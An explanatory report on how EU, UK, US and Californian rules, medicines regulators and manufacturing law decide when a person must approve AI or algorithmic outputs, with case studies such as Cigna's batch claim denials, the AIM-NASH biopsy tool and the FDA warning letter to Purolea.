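The general rule on human oversight in the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, but it does not require a person to approve each output. High-risk systems include many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, says that overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

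Someone who monitors a hiring tool and can switch it off could satisfy all this without approving any rankings, so Article 14 of the AI Act allows a human on the loop. The employer would still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, which may well require a person to decide on each rejection. A company that looks only at the AI Act could easily conclude that being able to stop the tool is enough to comply with the law.

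Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system, which it calls automation bias. That is a modest requirement, since even trained physicians followed bad advice in the Pakistani trial.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organisations may decide how to organise their staff for this.

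The Act does require approval for matches made by remote biometric identification systems, which can, for example, compare faces from a street camera with a database. The user of such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The reason given in the recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, is the significant consequences of an incorrect match. The two people may come from different organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system.

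A second check helps most if the two people make different mistakes. If each stops half of the wrong matches and their errors are independent, only a quarter of the wrong matches get through. But a wrong match usually shows somebody who looks like the suspect, which could mislead both people in the same way. In the worst case, both would miss the same wrong matches, and half would still get through.

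The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are among the uses where a wrong match can do the most harm. Under Article 26, police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match from a search of recorded material. This protection is weaker, since one officer's judgement could presumably satisfy it.

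None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force six days earlier, as National Law Review reports. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Until then, the GDPR is the main EU law requiring human involvement in automated decisions.

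### Why is a signature not enough?

California has one of the clearest rules that a person must decide. Under Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, health insurers may not let software deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The ban covers only denials, delays and modifications, which suggests that an insurer may let software approve a request on its own.

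The list of things to consider matters because a doctor can sign a denial without considering anything. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) described this practice at the insurer Cigna in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. A program checked each test or treatment against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. Doctors then signed denials for the mismatches in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said fifty denials took ten seconds.

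Cigna disputed the account, saying that the program was a simple sorting tool without AI, that it sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures, and that it didn't deny anybody care because the review took place after treatment. A review after treatment doesn't prevent care, but the patient may have to pay for it if the claim is denied.

Reviewing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, compared with 30,000 hours at six minutes each. The 1.2-second average could include some real reviews, since a doctor who spent two minutes on one claim and no time on the next 99 would have the same average. A doctor signed off on every claim, so the denials would have satisfied a rule that required only a signature. Under the ICO's tests, denials like these would count as solely automated.

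### What do the rules have in common?

These laws come from different fields, but they tend to require a person in similar circumstances.

| Rule | What triggers it | Must a person approve each decision first? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A legal or similarly significant effect on a person | Yes, outside the three exceptions |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same kind of effect | Mainly where the decision uses sensitive data, again with exceptions |
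| AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk use | Only for remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match |
| California Senate Bill 1120 | Denial, delay or change of care on grounds of medical necessity | Yes |

Severity matters in all of them. The ICO judges whether an effect is significant by its impact on things such as a person's money, job, health, education or housing. A video service's film recommendations are unlikely to have a significant effect. The same decision can be trivial for one person and serious for another. If an organisation can't reliably tell these people apart, the ICO wants it to apply the safeguards to everyone.

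A legal effect counts even if the sum involved is small. A fine, a visa refusal or a tax bill changes what someone is required or allowed to do, and people expect an authority to be accountable for that.

The texts are less explicit about reversibility, though it probably explains much of their focus on timing. A bank that freezes an account on suspicion of fraud can unfreeze it the next day, but it can't undo a rent payment the customer missed in the meantime. When a later correction would fully repair the harm, review on request protects people nearly as well as approval in advance.

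California most clearly requires individual judgement, because the professional there has to consider the particular patient. A score predicts that a person will behave like a group of similar people, which can be accurate on average but wrong about someone whose circumstances are unusual. By contrast, the ICO doesn't see a separate decision when software applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts.

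These criteria differ from the break-even calculation for approval, in which a company compares the cost of review with the loss it avoids. An insurer that wrongly denies a claim saves money, and the patient bears the loss. If the insurer counts only its own costs, reviewing denials will look wasteful even when the harm is large. This is a good reason for the law to require a review the company wouldn't pay for voluntarily.

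The same criteria leave out a lot of AI output. A coding agent that deletes a project file doesn't make a decision about a person. Software that records the nurse's report of a fainting patient probably doesn't either, because the record doesn't determine how anyone treats that patient. Medicines law imposes the duties to check such records.

### Do these rules make bad systems look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. Green cites evidence that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, such as recognising bad advice. Green argues that the policies also do harm, because the promise of a human check lets agencies adopt algorithms that would otherwise be too unreliable or controversial to use. When something goes wrong, attention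 turns to the frontline employee and away from whoever chose the algorithm.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, even though the company kept its method secret. The court allowed this partly because judges kept their discretion. The score could not determine the sentence, and it had to come with written warnings. If judges tend to follow the score anyway, their discretion helped the program gain approval without making its use any safer.

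Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed human oversight works, and would give the public a chance to review both claims.

The evidence on catch rates gives considerable support to the first step of this argument, but the rates vary so much between tasks that it can't hold everywhere. The second step is harder to test because we would need to know what an agency would do if it couldn't point to a human check. It might drop the algorithm, as Green hopes, or get permission to run it without human involvement. The UK's reform makes the second outcome look quite possible. Parliament relaxed the requirement for human involvement and added safeguards for the people affected, but the new articles don't require organisations to prove that their software is good enough to decide alone.

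Madeleine Elish raises an objection about the reviewer in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which compares the human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but the human in an automated system may end up protecting the technology and its makers by taking the blame. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, for example, much of the blame fell on operators who had only limited control over what the automation did. Naito applies the idea to reviewers of AI output, who can be held responsible without having meaningful control.

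An approval step can easily create this situation. If a wrong dose gets through, the log records who approved it, but not that the manager expected the queue to be empty by five o'clock.

The law offers some protection against this. Under the GDPR, the organisation that controls the data is responsible for complying and must be able to show that it does, so it can't pass that duty on to an employee. The AI Act also ties the reviewer's responsibility to some real control by requiring authority, training and support. But Cigna's doctors had plenty of authority, so authority alone doesn't guarantee careful review, and neither Article 14 nor the ICO's criteria specify how much time a reviewer should have.

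Accountability is also a good argument for a named decider, even if that person doesn't catch most errors. OQ faced a lender that couldn't explain the score and an agency that said it hadn't made the decision. If one identifiable person has to decide and give reasons, that person must at least obtain an explanation before refusing. An appeal is then more useful, because the applicant has reasons to dispute and a court has a decision to examine.

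The duty also slows denials down. If doctors had to spend six minutes on each of those 300,000 denials, Cigna would have needed about 90 doctors working eight hours a day on nothing else for the two months. An insurer in that position would probably deny fewer claims and have its doctors review only the denials it thought it could defend. That would help patients even if the doctors hardly ever disagreed with the software. The insurer would also pay some claims it could rightly have refused, and other customers would eventually cover the cost.

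The duty only has this effect if somebody enforces it. Under rules in many states, doctors were already expected to examine such claims before an insurer denied them, but denials still went out in batches. The ICO asks organisations to record how the person was involved in each decision. Such records could expose reviews of 1.2 seconds. To show that longer reviews are real checks, though, the organisation would need to test its reviewers with planted errors, ideally before the system goes live. These tests would supply some of the evidence Green wants, but none of the provisions above explicitly requires them.

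## How do medicines regulators judge which AI outputs need a person?

Medicines regulators consider how much a decision relies on an AI output and how much harm a wrong decision could do. They do this even when the output isn't about a particular person, such as a software measurement of how full a vial is. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has described this method in the most detail, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) uses much the same reasoning. Neither agency's general guidance on AI lists the outputs that a person must approve, so companies must work that out from the risk.

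### How much does the decision depend on the model?

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance on AI that produces information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company first states the question that the model will help to answer and the part the model will play in answering it. It then rates two things separately:

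- Model influence is the weight of the model's evidence relative to the other evidence on the question.
- Decision consequence is how serious the harm from a wrong answer would be, taking into account how likely that harm is.

Model risk rises with either the model's influence on the decision or the consequence of a wrong decision. The consequence rating doesn't depend on how the company uses the model, so a human check can lower the model's influence but not the consequence. For example, sending the wrong patient home is equally dangerous whether a person or the model decides it.

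The draft's first example is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant spent 24 hours under observation in hospital after dosing, although some turned out to be at low risk. For the next trial, the company wants a model to predict each participant's risk from their initial characteristics and laboratory values. Those predicted to be at low risk would go home. The model risk is high because both the model's influence and the consequence of an error are high. The prediction alone determines who goes home, and somebody wrongly sent home could have the reaction there and not get proper treatment.

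In the second example, a camera system checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. A badly filled vial could lead to a medication error, for instance if a nurse can't draw out the labeled amount, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample of each batch before release. Because of this independent evidence, the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the model risk as medium.

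The rating determines how much proof the company should have that the model works. High-risk models should meet stricter performance criteria, and the agency may want details of their design, training data and testing that it wouldn't request for a low-risk model. If the proof is insufficient, the company can reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence. It can also test the model more rigorously, add controls, change the modelling approach, or narrow or abandon the model's use.

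A human check could presumably count as a control or as other evidence, though the draft doesn't say so. It does say that when there is a "human in the loop", the company should evaluate how the human and the AI perform as a team. This is good advice, because a model's accuracy doesn't measure how many of its errors the reviewer catches.

These are all recommendations, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. In late July 2026, the US health department's database still listed the guidance as an FDA draft.

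### When does a second check lower the risk?

In the second example, nobody approves the camera's reading of each vial. Measuring a sample makes up for this only if it would reveal the errors that the camera misses. Suppose the manufacturer measures 20 vials per batch. If a badly adjusted machine has underfilled one vial in five, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. If only one vial in 100 is underfilled, the chance is about 18%. The sample protects well against a widespread fault, but catching scattered underfilled vials still depends almost entirely on the camera, so "low influence" seems to understate its role there.

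In the trial, a doctor could confirm each decision to send someone home. The benefit depends on what the doctor adds to the model's label. Suppose 20 participants would have the reaction, and the model labels two of them low-risk. If the doctor sees only the label and stops one wrong label in seven (about the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands), an average of 1.7 of the two would still go home.

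Now suppose the doctor examines everyone without seeing the label and misses the danger in 30% of those who would have the reaction. If participants go home only when both the doctor and the model classify them as low-risk, and their errors are independent, the average falls to 0.6. More people would stay in hospital unnecessarily, because the doctor would also hold back some whom the model had correctly classified as low-risk.

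Under the draft's definition, a doctor who does a separate examination lowers the model's influence, because the examination adds other evidence. A doctor who only confirms the model's labels leaves its influence almost as high as before, just as a loan refusal can depend on a credit score even when a bank employee signs it. This is an inference, because neither of the draft's examples includes a human check of the model's output.

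### What do the European and joint documents ask of people?

EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) uses two labels instead of a single rating. "High patient risk" applies where errors could affect patient safety. "High regulatory impact" applies where the output could substantially affect a regulator's decision, for example because it determines the main result of a late-stage trial. A model that helps set the recommended dose of an approved medicine gets both labels.

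The paper's most explicit request for human checking is that people closely supervise AI when it drafts, edits or translates product information. Because language models can produce plausible but wrong or incomplete text, the company's quality review should ensure that everything the model wrote is correct before the regulator receives it. This comes close to approval of every output, although the paper doesn't specify who should approve what.

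For dosing, where an error can do harm much sooner, the paper concentrates on the model and its instructions. Developers should test high-risk models on newly collected data. Prescribers need guidance they can assess critically and a fallback treatment plan in case the technology fails. The paper may treat dosing differently because a reviewer can compare a sentence with its source, but a doctor can't easily verify a dose that a model calculated from many measurements.

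The paper also accepts that some models run without a human in the loop. For all models, and especially these, it calls for a plan that covers likely failures, their consequences, how the company will detect and correct them, and what would lead the company to suspend the model.

In January 2026 the two agencies jointly issued ten short principles, published in Europe as EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). The first is that AI should align with "human-centric values", which is too general for a company to work out who should approve what. In the second, the agencies ask for oversight in proportion to the model's risk in its particular use. In the eighth, they ask companies to assess the complete system, including how people and the AI interact. They do not ask for approval of each output in any of the ten.

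These documents aren't binding either. *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, by the law firm McGuireWoods, notes that the principles are not formal industry guidance. The reflection paper describes the EMA's current thinking. But a company that ignores them takes a risk, because the same agencies assess its applications. In a trial with high patient risk or high regulatory impact, the EMA may ask for a model's full architecture, development logs and training data, unless it has already accepted the method for that use. Binding duties come from the rules on trials, manufacturing and drug safety. Annex 22, still a draft, would add to the manufacturing rules.

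### How much can a pathologist change?

One regulator has applied this reasoning to a tool that reads liver biopsies. In the disease MASH, fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. To test a drug, researchers take small samples of liver tissue before and after treatment. Pathologists score four features: fat and inflammation from 0 to 3, swollen cells ("ballooning") from 0 to 2, and scarring ("fibrosis") from 0 to 4. Researchers use the scores to help decide who can enter the trial and whether the drug worked.

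Pathologists often disagree about these scores, so trials normally rely on a consensus of three, according to EMA. AIM-NASH, made by the US company PathAI, scores all four features from a scanned image. EMA agreed in its *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) that a single pathologist may use the tool to select patients and measure results in phase 2 and phase 3 trials.

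The pathologist first checks that the sample is usable and looks for signs of other disease, then accepts or rejects each score. In December 2025, the FDA qualified AIM-NASH as its first AI tool for drug development (FDA, 2025). Under that qualification too, pathologists review the whole slide and remain responsible for the interpretation (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA cleared 1st AI tool for liver disease trials*).

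The pathologist must accept or reject each score before it counts, so they are in the loop in the strict sense. But they have limited power to change the result. They accept the tool's score even if their own would be one point higher or lower. If the difference is two points, they reject the tool's score and a second pathologist looks at the case. If the two pathologists can't agree, the first one's score stands.

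The EMA considers this workflow acceptable because it should reduce individual bias and inconsistency. But a one-point difference in a score can decide whether treatment counts as a success. In a phase 3 trial of the drug resmetirom, for example, an improvement of one fibrosis stage was enough, provided the other features had not worsened.

The main validation study used 1,501 biopsies from three drug trials. Pairs of expert pathologists set a reference score for each biopsy, and a third expert settled disagreements. Eight pathologists then scored the biopsies by hand, with at least three readings per biopsy, and six scored them with the tool. The study measured agreement with the reference by a linearly weighted kappa:

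κ = 1 − (average gap between the scores ÷ average gap expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A two-point gap counts twice as much as a one-point gap. To pass, assisted reading had to be no more than 0.1 worse than reading by hand, after allowing for statistical uncertainty.

| Feature | Pathologists by hand | Pathologists with the tool | Tool alone |
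|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 |

Assisted reading passed on all four features and was clearly better than reading by hand for inflammation and ballooning. The pathologists' review contributed almost nothing to this, raising kappa by 0.017 for fibrosis and by 0.003 or less for the other features.

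The study's rules left the pathologists little room to change the tool's scores. Depending on the feature, they differed from the tool by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, but the tool's score stood in those cases. They differed by two points in only 0.3% to 1.8%. The study therefore can't show whether the pathologists would have improved the scores if allowed to make one-point changes. They might have made some scores worse, as people often did in the pooled experiments where the AI outperformed them.

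These numbers also leave out part of the pathologist's job. The pathologists found fewer than 4% of biopsies impossible to score, and in a real trial they could ask for a new stain or scan. That option matters because the tool's scores can change with the image. When three sites scanned the same slides for the European application, the scores agreed only 85% to 91% of the time, depending on the feature, although *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, a paper on the tool's development, reports perfectly reproducible scores.

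The tool saves a lot of reading. If three pathologists each read 1,000 biopsies, they make 3,000 readings. With the tool, one pathologist makes 1,000, and a second looks at no more than about 73 rejected cases. (That assumes a two-point difference in 1.8% of cases for every feature, always on different biopsies.)

The tool also makes pathologists far more consistent. On about 80 biopsies that several pathologists read with it, agreement (kappa) between any two of them was at least 0.9 for every feature. With manual scoring, kappa ranged from about −0.05 to 0.73. Consistent scores help a trial detect a real effect, but two pathologists who start from the same score and can rarely change it will agree even when the score is wrong.

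Such shared errors might consistently favour a drug, so the EMA also looked at completed trials that the tool had rescored without a pathologist. In a phase 2 trial of resmetirom, the main pathologist found that 56% of treated patients and 26% of those on placebo had improved by at least two points on the combined score for fat, inflammation and ballooning. The tool's scores put these figures at 41% and 19%. In a trial of another drug, pegbelfermin, only the tool's scores showed a statistically significant effect. Because the tool made some effects look larger and others smaller, the agency saw no sign of systematic bias. It still advises companies to check whether a drug's effect depends on who scores the rejected slides.

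The evidence is weaker for mild disease. Assisted reading was slightly worse than unassisted reading at separating the two lowest fibrosis stages from the rest (0.497 against 0.539), and the uncertainty was too large to rule out a loss of more than 0.1. Fewer than 1% of the biopsies had no fibrosis. The acceptance covers only the current, locked version of the tool, and major changes may require a new assessment.

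The tool's influence on the trial's result remains high, judged by how often a pathologist can change the score. The pathologist seems mainly to exclude unsuitable samples and stop the occasional gross error. The validation study is the basis for trusting the remaining scores.

### Where do common tasks fall?

The table runs roughly from the lowest stakes to the highest. The order is an inference, because the two agencies use different scales.

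| Task | Placement | Who places it there |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the literature for ideas for new drugs | Low risk | Inference, as part of drug discovery |
| Choosing molecules to develop | Low regulatory impact if errors affect only the developer | EMA |
| Drafting a submission to a regulator | Outside the framework if it doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results | FDA |
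| Exploratory analysis of early trial data | Often low risk | EMA |
| Drafting or translating product information | Close human supervision and a check of all text | EMA |
| Checking the fill volume of vials, with a measured sample | Medium model risk | FDA |
| Scoring biopsies for the main result of a late-stage trial | High regulatory impact | Inference from the EMA's definition |
| Deciding which trial participants can go home | High model risk | FDA |
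| Choosing a treatment or dose for trial participants | High patient risk | EMA |

A task can't be classified by its name alone, because the risk also depends on how its output is used. If a literature search misses a promising molecule, the developer loses an opportunity, but missing a report of harm from a medicine already on sale could delay a warning to patients. Similarly, the EMA expects stricter standards for drug discovery results once they become part of the evidence in an application. If a model that drafts a submission also summarises the trial data, the exclusion for drafting probably wouldn't apply, because a wrong number could change what the regulator believes about the drug.

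The agencies mostly don't specify what a person should do at each level. For a low-risk literature search, it seems enough for researchers to open the papers they intend to rely on. Having a person approve every passage of product information is justified because many doctors and patients will use the text and there is time to check it.

Neither agency's general guidance explicitly says that a doctor must approve each dose a model proposes before a trial participant receives it, but leaving the doctor out would be hard to justify when a mistake could kill someone. The doctor would need to see the participant's laboratory values and earlier doses as well as the model's proposal. Before the trial, the company could plant wrong doses in simulated cases and measure what share the doctors catch. This would be one way to follow the FDA's advice to test the human and the AI as a team.

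## Who releases a batch of medicine, and what may AI do before that?

In the EU and the US, people must approve the release of every batch of medicine before it goes on sale, no matter how much of the earlier work AI has done. Regulators' guidance on AI leaves companies to decide most approvals based on risk, but older good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules require this one.

### From the filling line to the pharmacy

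Suppose a factory in Ireland makes 50,000 vials of an injectable antibiotic as one batch.

1. Before production, quality staff approve the specifications, which set limits for properties such as strength and purity. They also approve the master record, which contains the instructions for each step.
2. During production, operators and machines record weights, temperatures, times and who did what. A camera system removes cracked vials.
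3. The laboratory tests samples from the batch against the specifications.
4. Somebody investigates each departure from the instructions, known as a deviation. In this batch, the filling line stopped for 40 minutes, while the procedure allows 30.
5. Quality staff review the records, the test results and the investigation.
6. A Qualified Person, the named expert required by EU law, certifies the batch. Only then may the warehouse move it to the stock for sale.

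The last step follows the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the part of the EU's GMP guide on batch release. Until a batch has its certificate, it must stay at the factory or travel under quarantine to another approved site. The company also needs safeguards against early release, such as separate storage or a validated computer system (one the company has documented evidence works) that blocks the transfer. If the Qualified Person is away and has no stand-in, the vials stay where they are.

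The 40-minute stop doesn't automatically block the release. A Qualified Person may certify a batch despite an unexpected deviation if the ingredients, packaging and product still meet their registered specifications. A risk assessment must also conclude that any effect on quality, safety or efficacy is negligible, and the company should correct the root cause. If the antibiotic slowly breaks down at room temperature, the investigators would need to find out how long the solution stood in the tank and compare that with what they know about its stability. They should also consider adding the batch to the company's long-term stability tests.

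Software can easily check that 40 minutes exceeds a limit of 30. Deciding whether the extra ten minutes matter for this product takes more judgement, and the answer may depend on facts that nobody recorded.

### How much does the Qualified Person check in person?

Under Annex 16, the Qualified Person must personally ensure only three things: that the company's manufacturing licence permits the certification, that the company has met any additional national requirements, and that a register records the certification. They are also responsible for ensuring 21 other points, including that the records are complete, that production and testing remain validated, and that investigations have gone far enough to support release. They may delegate this work to trained staff or third parties. The European Commission accepts that Qualified Persons have to rely on the company's quality system, but expects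 them to have continuing assurance that the system is reliable.

A Qualified Person can therefore certify a batch quickly without being careless, because other people have already examined the parts, though the certification is only as reliable as their work. The doctors at Cigna who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim, by contrast, were supposed to examine it themselves.

AI could weaken this arrangement without changing who gives the final approval. Suppose staff investigated three deviations, but a language model's summary for the Qualified Person covers only two. The summary would still read well despite the omission, and the Qualified Person would still be responsible for the batch. A safer design would take the list of deviations directly from the company's database and use the model, if at all, only to describe each one.

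Annex 16 allows the company to delegate some of the 21 points to "appropriately trained personnel or third parties". Software is neither, so the most natural reading is that a person does the delegated task, perhaps with AI as a tool, and answers for the result. The annex dates from 2015 and doesn't address delegation to AI systems.

New EU legislation replaces the 2001 directive on which Annex 16 rests, according to ECA Academy's *EU Pharma Package*. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) reports that the EU published the new medicines directive on 3 December 2026. It enters into force on 23 December, and most of the reform applies from December 2028. The role of the Qualified Person seems likely to continue, since an annex to the proposal sets out the conditions for qualifying as one, according to ECA Academy's *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*.

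### What does the US quality unit have to approve?

US rules have a quality unit, rather than a named expert, decide whether to release a batch. Under eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit*, this unit approves or rejects ingredients, containers, labels and finished drugs. It must also approve or reject every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity.

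The US rule on records is stricter than its European counterpart. eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* requires the quality unit to review and approve all production and control records before the company releases a batch. The company must thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy, even if the batch has already been distributed, and extend the investigation to other batches and products that the same problem may have affected. For example, if a worn valve stopped the filling line, investigators would also have to check other medicines filled on that line.

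The US sections and Annex 16 don't mention AI, so they make no exception for it. A specification needs the quality unit's approval whether a chemist or a language model drafted it.

### What went wrong at Purolea?

The FDA applied this principle to a small manufacturer of homeopathic drugs in Michigan. According to the FDA's warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company told inspectors that it had used AI agents to write its specifications, procedures and master production records. It had not checked that these documents were accurate and complied with GMP. The FDA treated this as a violation of the quality unit's duty to approve procedures and specifications.

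The inspectors also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without first showing that its production process reliably gives a product of the right quality, a step called process validation. The company replied that it hadn't known about this requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

An approval step alone might not have prevented that mistake. A reviewer who had never heard of process validation would have found nothing missing from the documents and could have signed them in good faith. The FDA also advised Purolea to have a qualified consultant audit the whole operation if it resumes production. That would probably help more than a signature from someone who also didn't know about process validation.

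The plant had many problems besides its use of AI. Inspectors saw insects, leaves and filth. Purolea released products without testing them for microbes and did not adequately test its ingredients, including some at risk of a kind of contamination that has caused fatal poisonings elsewhere. The quality unit did not ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. Purolea also marketed two products as relieving shingles and genital herpes without the approval such drugs need. Because the company skipped so many checks, we can learn little from its case about how AI-written documents would fare in a well-run factory.

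Purolea has stopped making drugs. If it resumes and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised human member of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". This wording is broader than the regulation, which covers procedures and specifications that affect the drug. Taken literally, the wording would include an AI's suggestion for a training slide.

Other manufacturers have to follow the regulation that Purolea broke, but the warning letter to Purolea doesn't require them to clear every AI suggestion. A warning letter addresses one company's violations and does not create a general rule.

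### What would the EU's draft rules on AI allow?

The EU's planned rules deal with AI directly. The draft *Annex 22*, published in July 2025, covers models used in manufacturing that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, developed the draft with EMA's inspectors.

For these critical uses, the draft allows only models that are static and deterministic. A static model doesn't learn from new data while in use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. Large language models and other generative AI "should not be used in critical GMP applications". For non-critical work, qualified staff must be responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

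A model with repeatable output can still be inaccurate. If a fixed model mistakes a certain scratch for a crack, it will do so every time it gets the same image. The advantage of a fixed model is that last month's tests still apply to it, so a company that finds an error knows the error will remain until someone changes the model.

The draft also requires an expert in the process to approve the description of the model's use and the criteria for passing its tests. The test data must cover rare cases as well as common ones and exclude any data used to develop the model. To pass, the model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces.

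That last requirement may be the hardest to meet. Drapeau (2026) says in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process. If a company doesn't know whether its inspectors find 70% or 95% of cracked vials, it can't tell whether a model that finds 85% is good enough.

### Can a reviewer make up for less testing?

The draft's human-in-the-loop rules, in sections 3.3 and 10.5, apply when an operator uses a model's output to help make a decision and the company has tested that model less thoroughly. The company must then also monitor the operator's performance, and the operator may have to review every output.

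This lets a company replace some evidence about the model with evidence about the person, which makes sense only if the person can find the errors that testing would have revealed. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a European drug company where people couldn't. The company had built an AI tool that proposed a risk rating for each deviation, and its quality team approved the ratings one by one. A later review of several months of ratings showed that one site's deviations always came out as medium or low.

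The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the model didn't find familiar words such as "sterile", it rated the deviation low or medium. Some of the deviations should have been rated high, yet each rating had looked plausible to the person who approved it.

This is a consultant's account of an unnamed client, without figures, but the mechanism is convincing. If one deviation in ten were normally high-risk, a run of 60 without any would happen by chance only about once in 550 times. No single one of those 60 ratings would look odd. (A packaging site may really have fewer high-risk deviations, so the pattern would be a reason to investigate and not proof of an error.)

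The company's remedy was to check more carefully where it used the model. It now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the model at a site whose data were not used to train it. The PIC/S draft similarly requires companies to assess changes in how they use a model and to monitor whether new inputs still resemble those it was tested for. These controls apply in addition to any human review.

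### Does approval make a use non-critical?

The draft is about critical uses, and its section 3.3 covers models that only inform a human decision. This suggests that a human decision does not by itself make a use non-critical. The draft doesn't define "direct impact", however, so a company could argue that a language model has no direct impact on a medicine if a person approves everything it writes. If that argument were accepted, the company could avoid the ban on generative AI by adding a signature, much as lenders might have avoided the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

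The model's task also matters. Drapeau distinguishes finding and summarising similar past deviations for an investigator from determining the probable cause of a new one. The table applies this distinction and the draft's wording to the antibiotic batch. The answers are inferences, except in the last row.

| Task before release | Could AI do it under the draft? | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|
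| Remove cracked vials | Yes, if the model is fixed and tested | Set the criteria and monitor the results |
| Rate the risk of a deviation | Yes, if the model is fixed and tested, but not with a language model | Approve each rating if testing was limited, and compare ratings over time |
| Find similar past deviations | Probably, even with a language model | Read the original reports and look for others |
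| Determine why the line stopped | Not with a language model | Investigate and decide on the cause |
| Certify the batch | No, because Annex 16 requires a Qualified Person | Certify or refuse |

The use in the third row is less safe than it looks, because if the model misses two earlier stops on the same line, the investigator may treat a recurring fault as a one-off. Staff would also have to search the database themselves, at least until they know how often the model misses relevant cases.

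### Why might the ban on generative AI change?

The consultation on the draft ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online. EMA's Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the group of inspectors responsible for the draft, told Cell & Gene in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the feedback clearly favoured judging AI by its risk and use rather than its technology. Commenters also wanted a separate section on training data and bias.

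The objection has some force, because a rule based on technology can treat similar risks differently. A fixed classifier that wrongly rates a deviation as harmless can do as much damage as a language model that makes the same mistake. The case for the ban is that the usual controls are harder to apply to a language model. Drapeau gives four reasons:

- A company can't inspect the vast training data of a commercial model, so it can't show that its test cases weren't among them.
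- A model's explanation of its answer is just more output, and may not describe how it reached that answer.
- The probability that a model assigns to its words is not the probability that they are true, so the model may not flag the cases it should leave undecided.
- The supplier can change the model without the company's control.

Two of these problems have at least partial solutions. The draft allows companies to collect test data after a model's training is complete, so they could test the model on deviation reports written since then. They could also run their own fixed copy of a published model and set it to always choose the most probable next word, which makes its output far more repeatable. The draft would still rule out this copy, because it excludes large language models by name. Unreliable explanations and confidence scores are harder to fix, and they are better reasons for caution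 than variable output.

Drapeau doesn't think the ban matters much, because a person remains accountable for the final decision either way. He would test the person and the system together, as manufacturers of sterile medicines already do with their filling operations. Staff run the whole process with a growth medium in place of the medicine, and the people and equipment pass or fail together. For AI, a test could check whether a reviewer under normal time pressure spots an invented reference or an altered fact.

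A pass would apply only to that person using that version of the system for that task. With six reviewers and three tasks, a company would need 18 such tests for each version, or 216 a year if the supplier made a significant update every month. That much testing would give companies a good reason to keep the same version for longer.

EMA held a workshop on these questions on 30 June and 1 July 2026. According to its event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, the consultation suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI in manufacturing. EMA asked experts how far guardrails (controls that block or contain bad output) could make this safe, and what human-in-the-loop oversight would still be necessary. It also asked whether any critical decisions are ones for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

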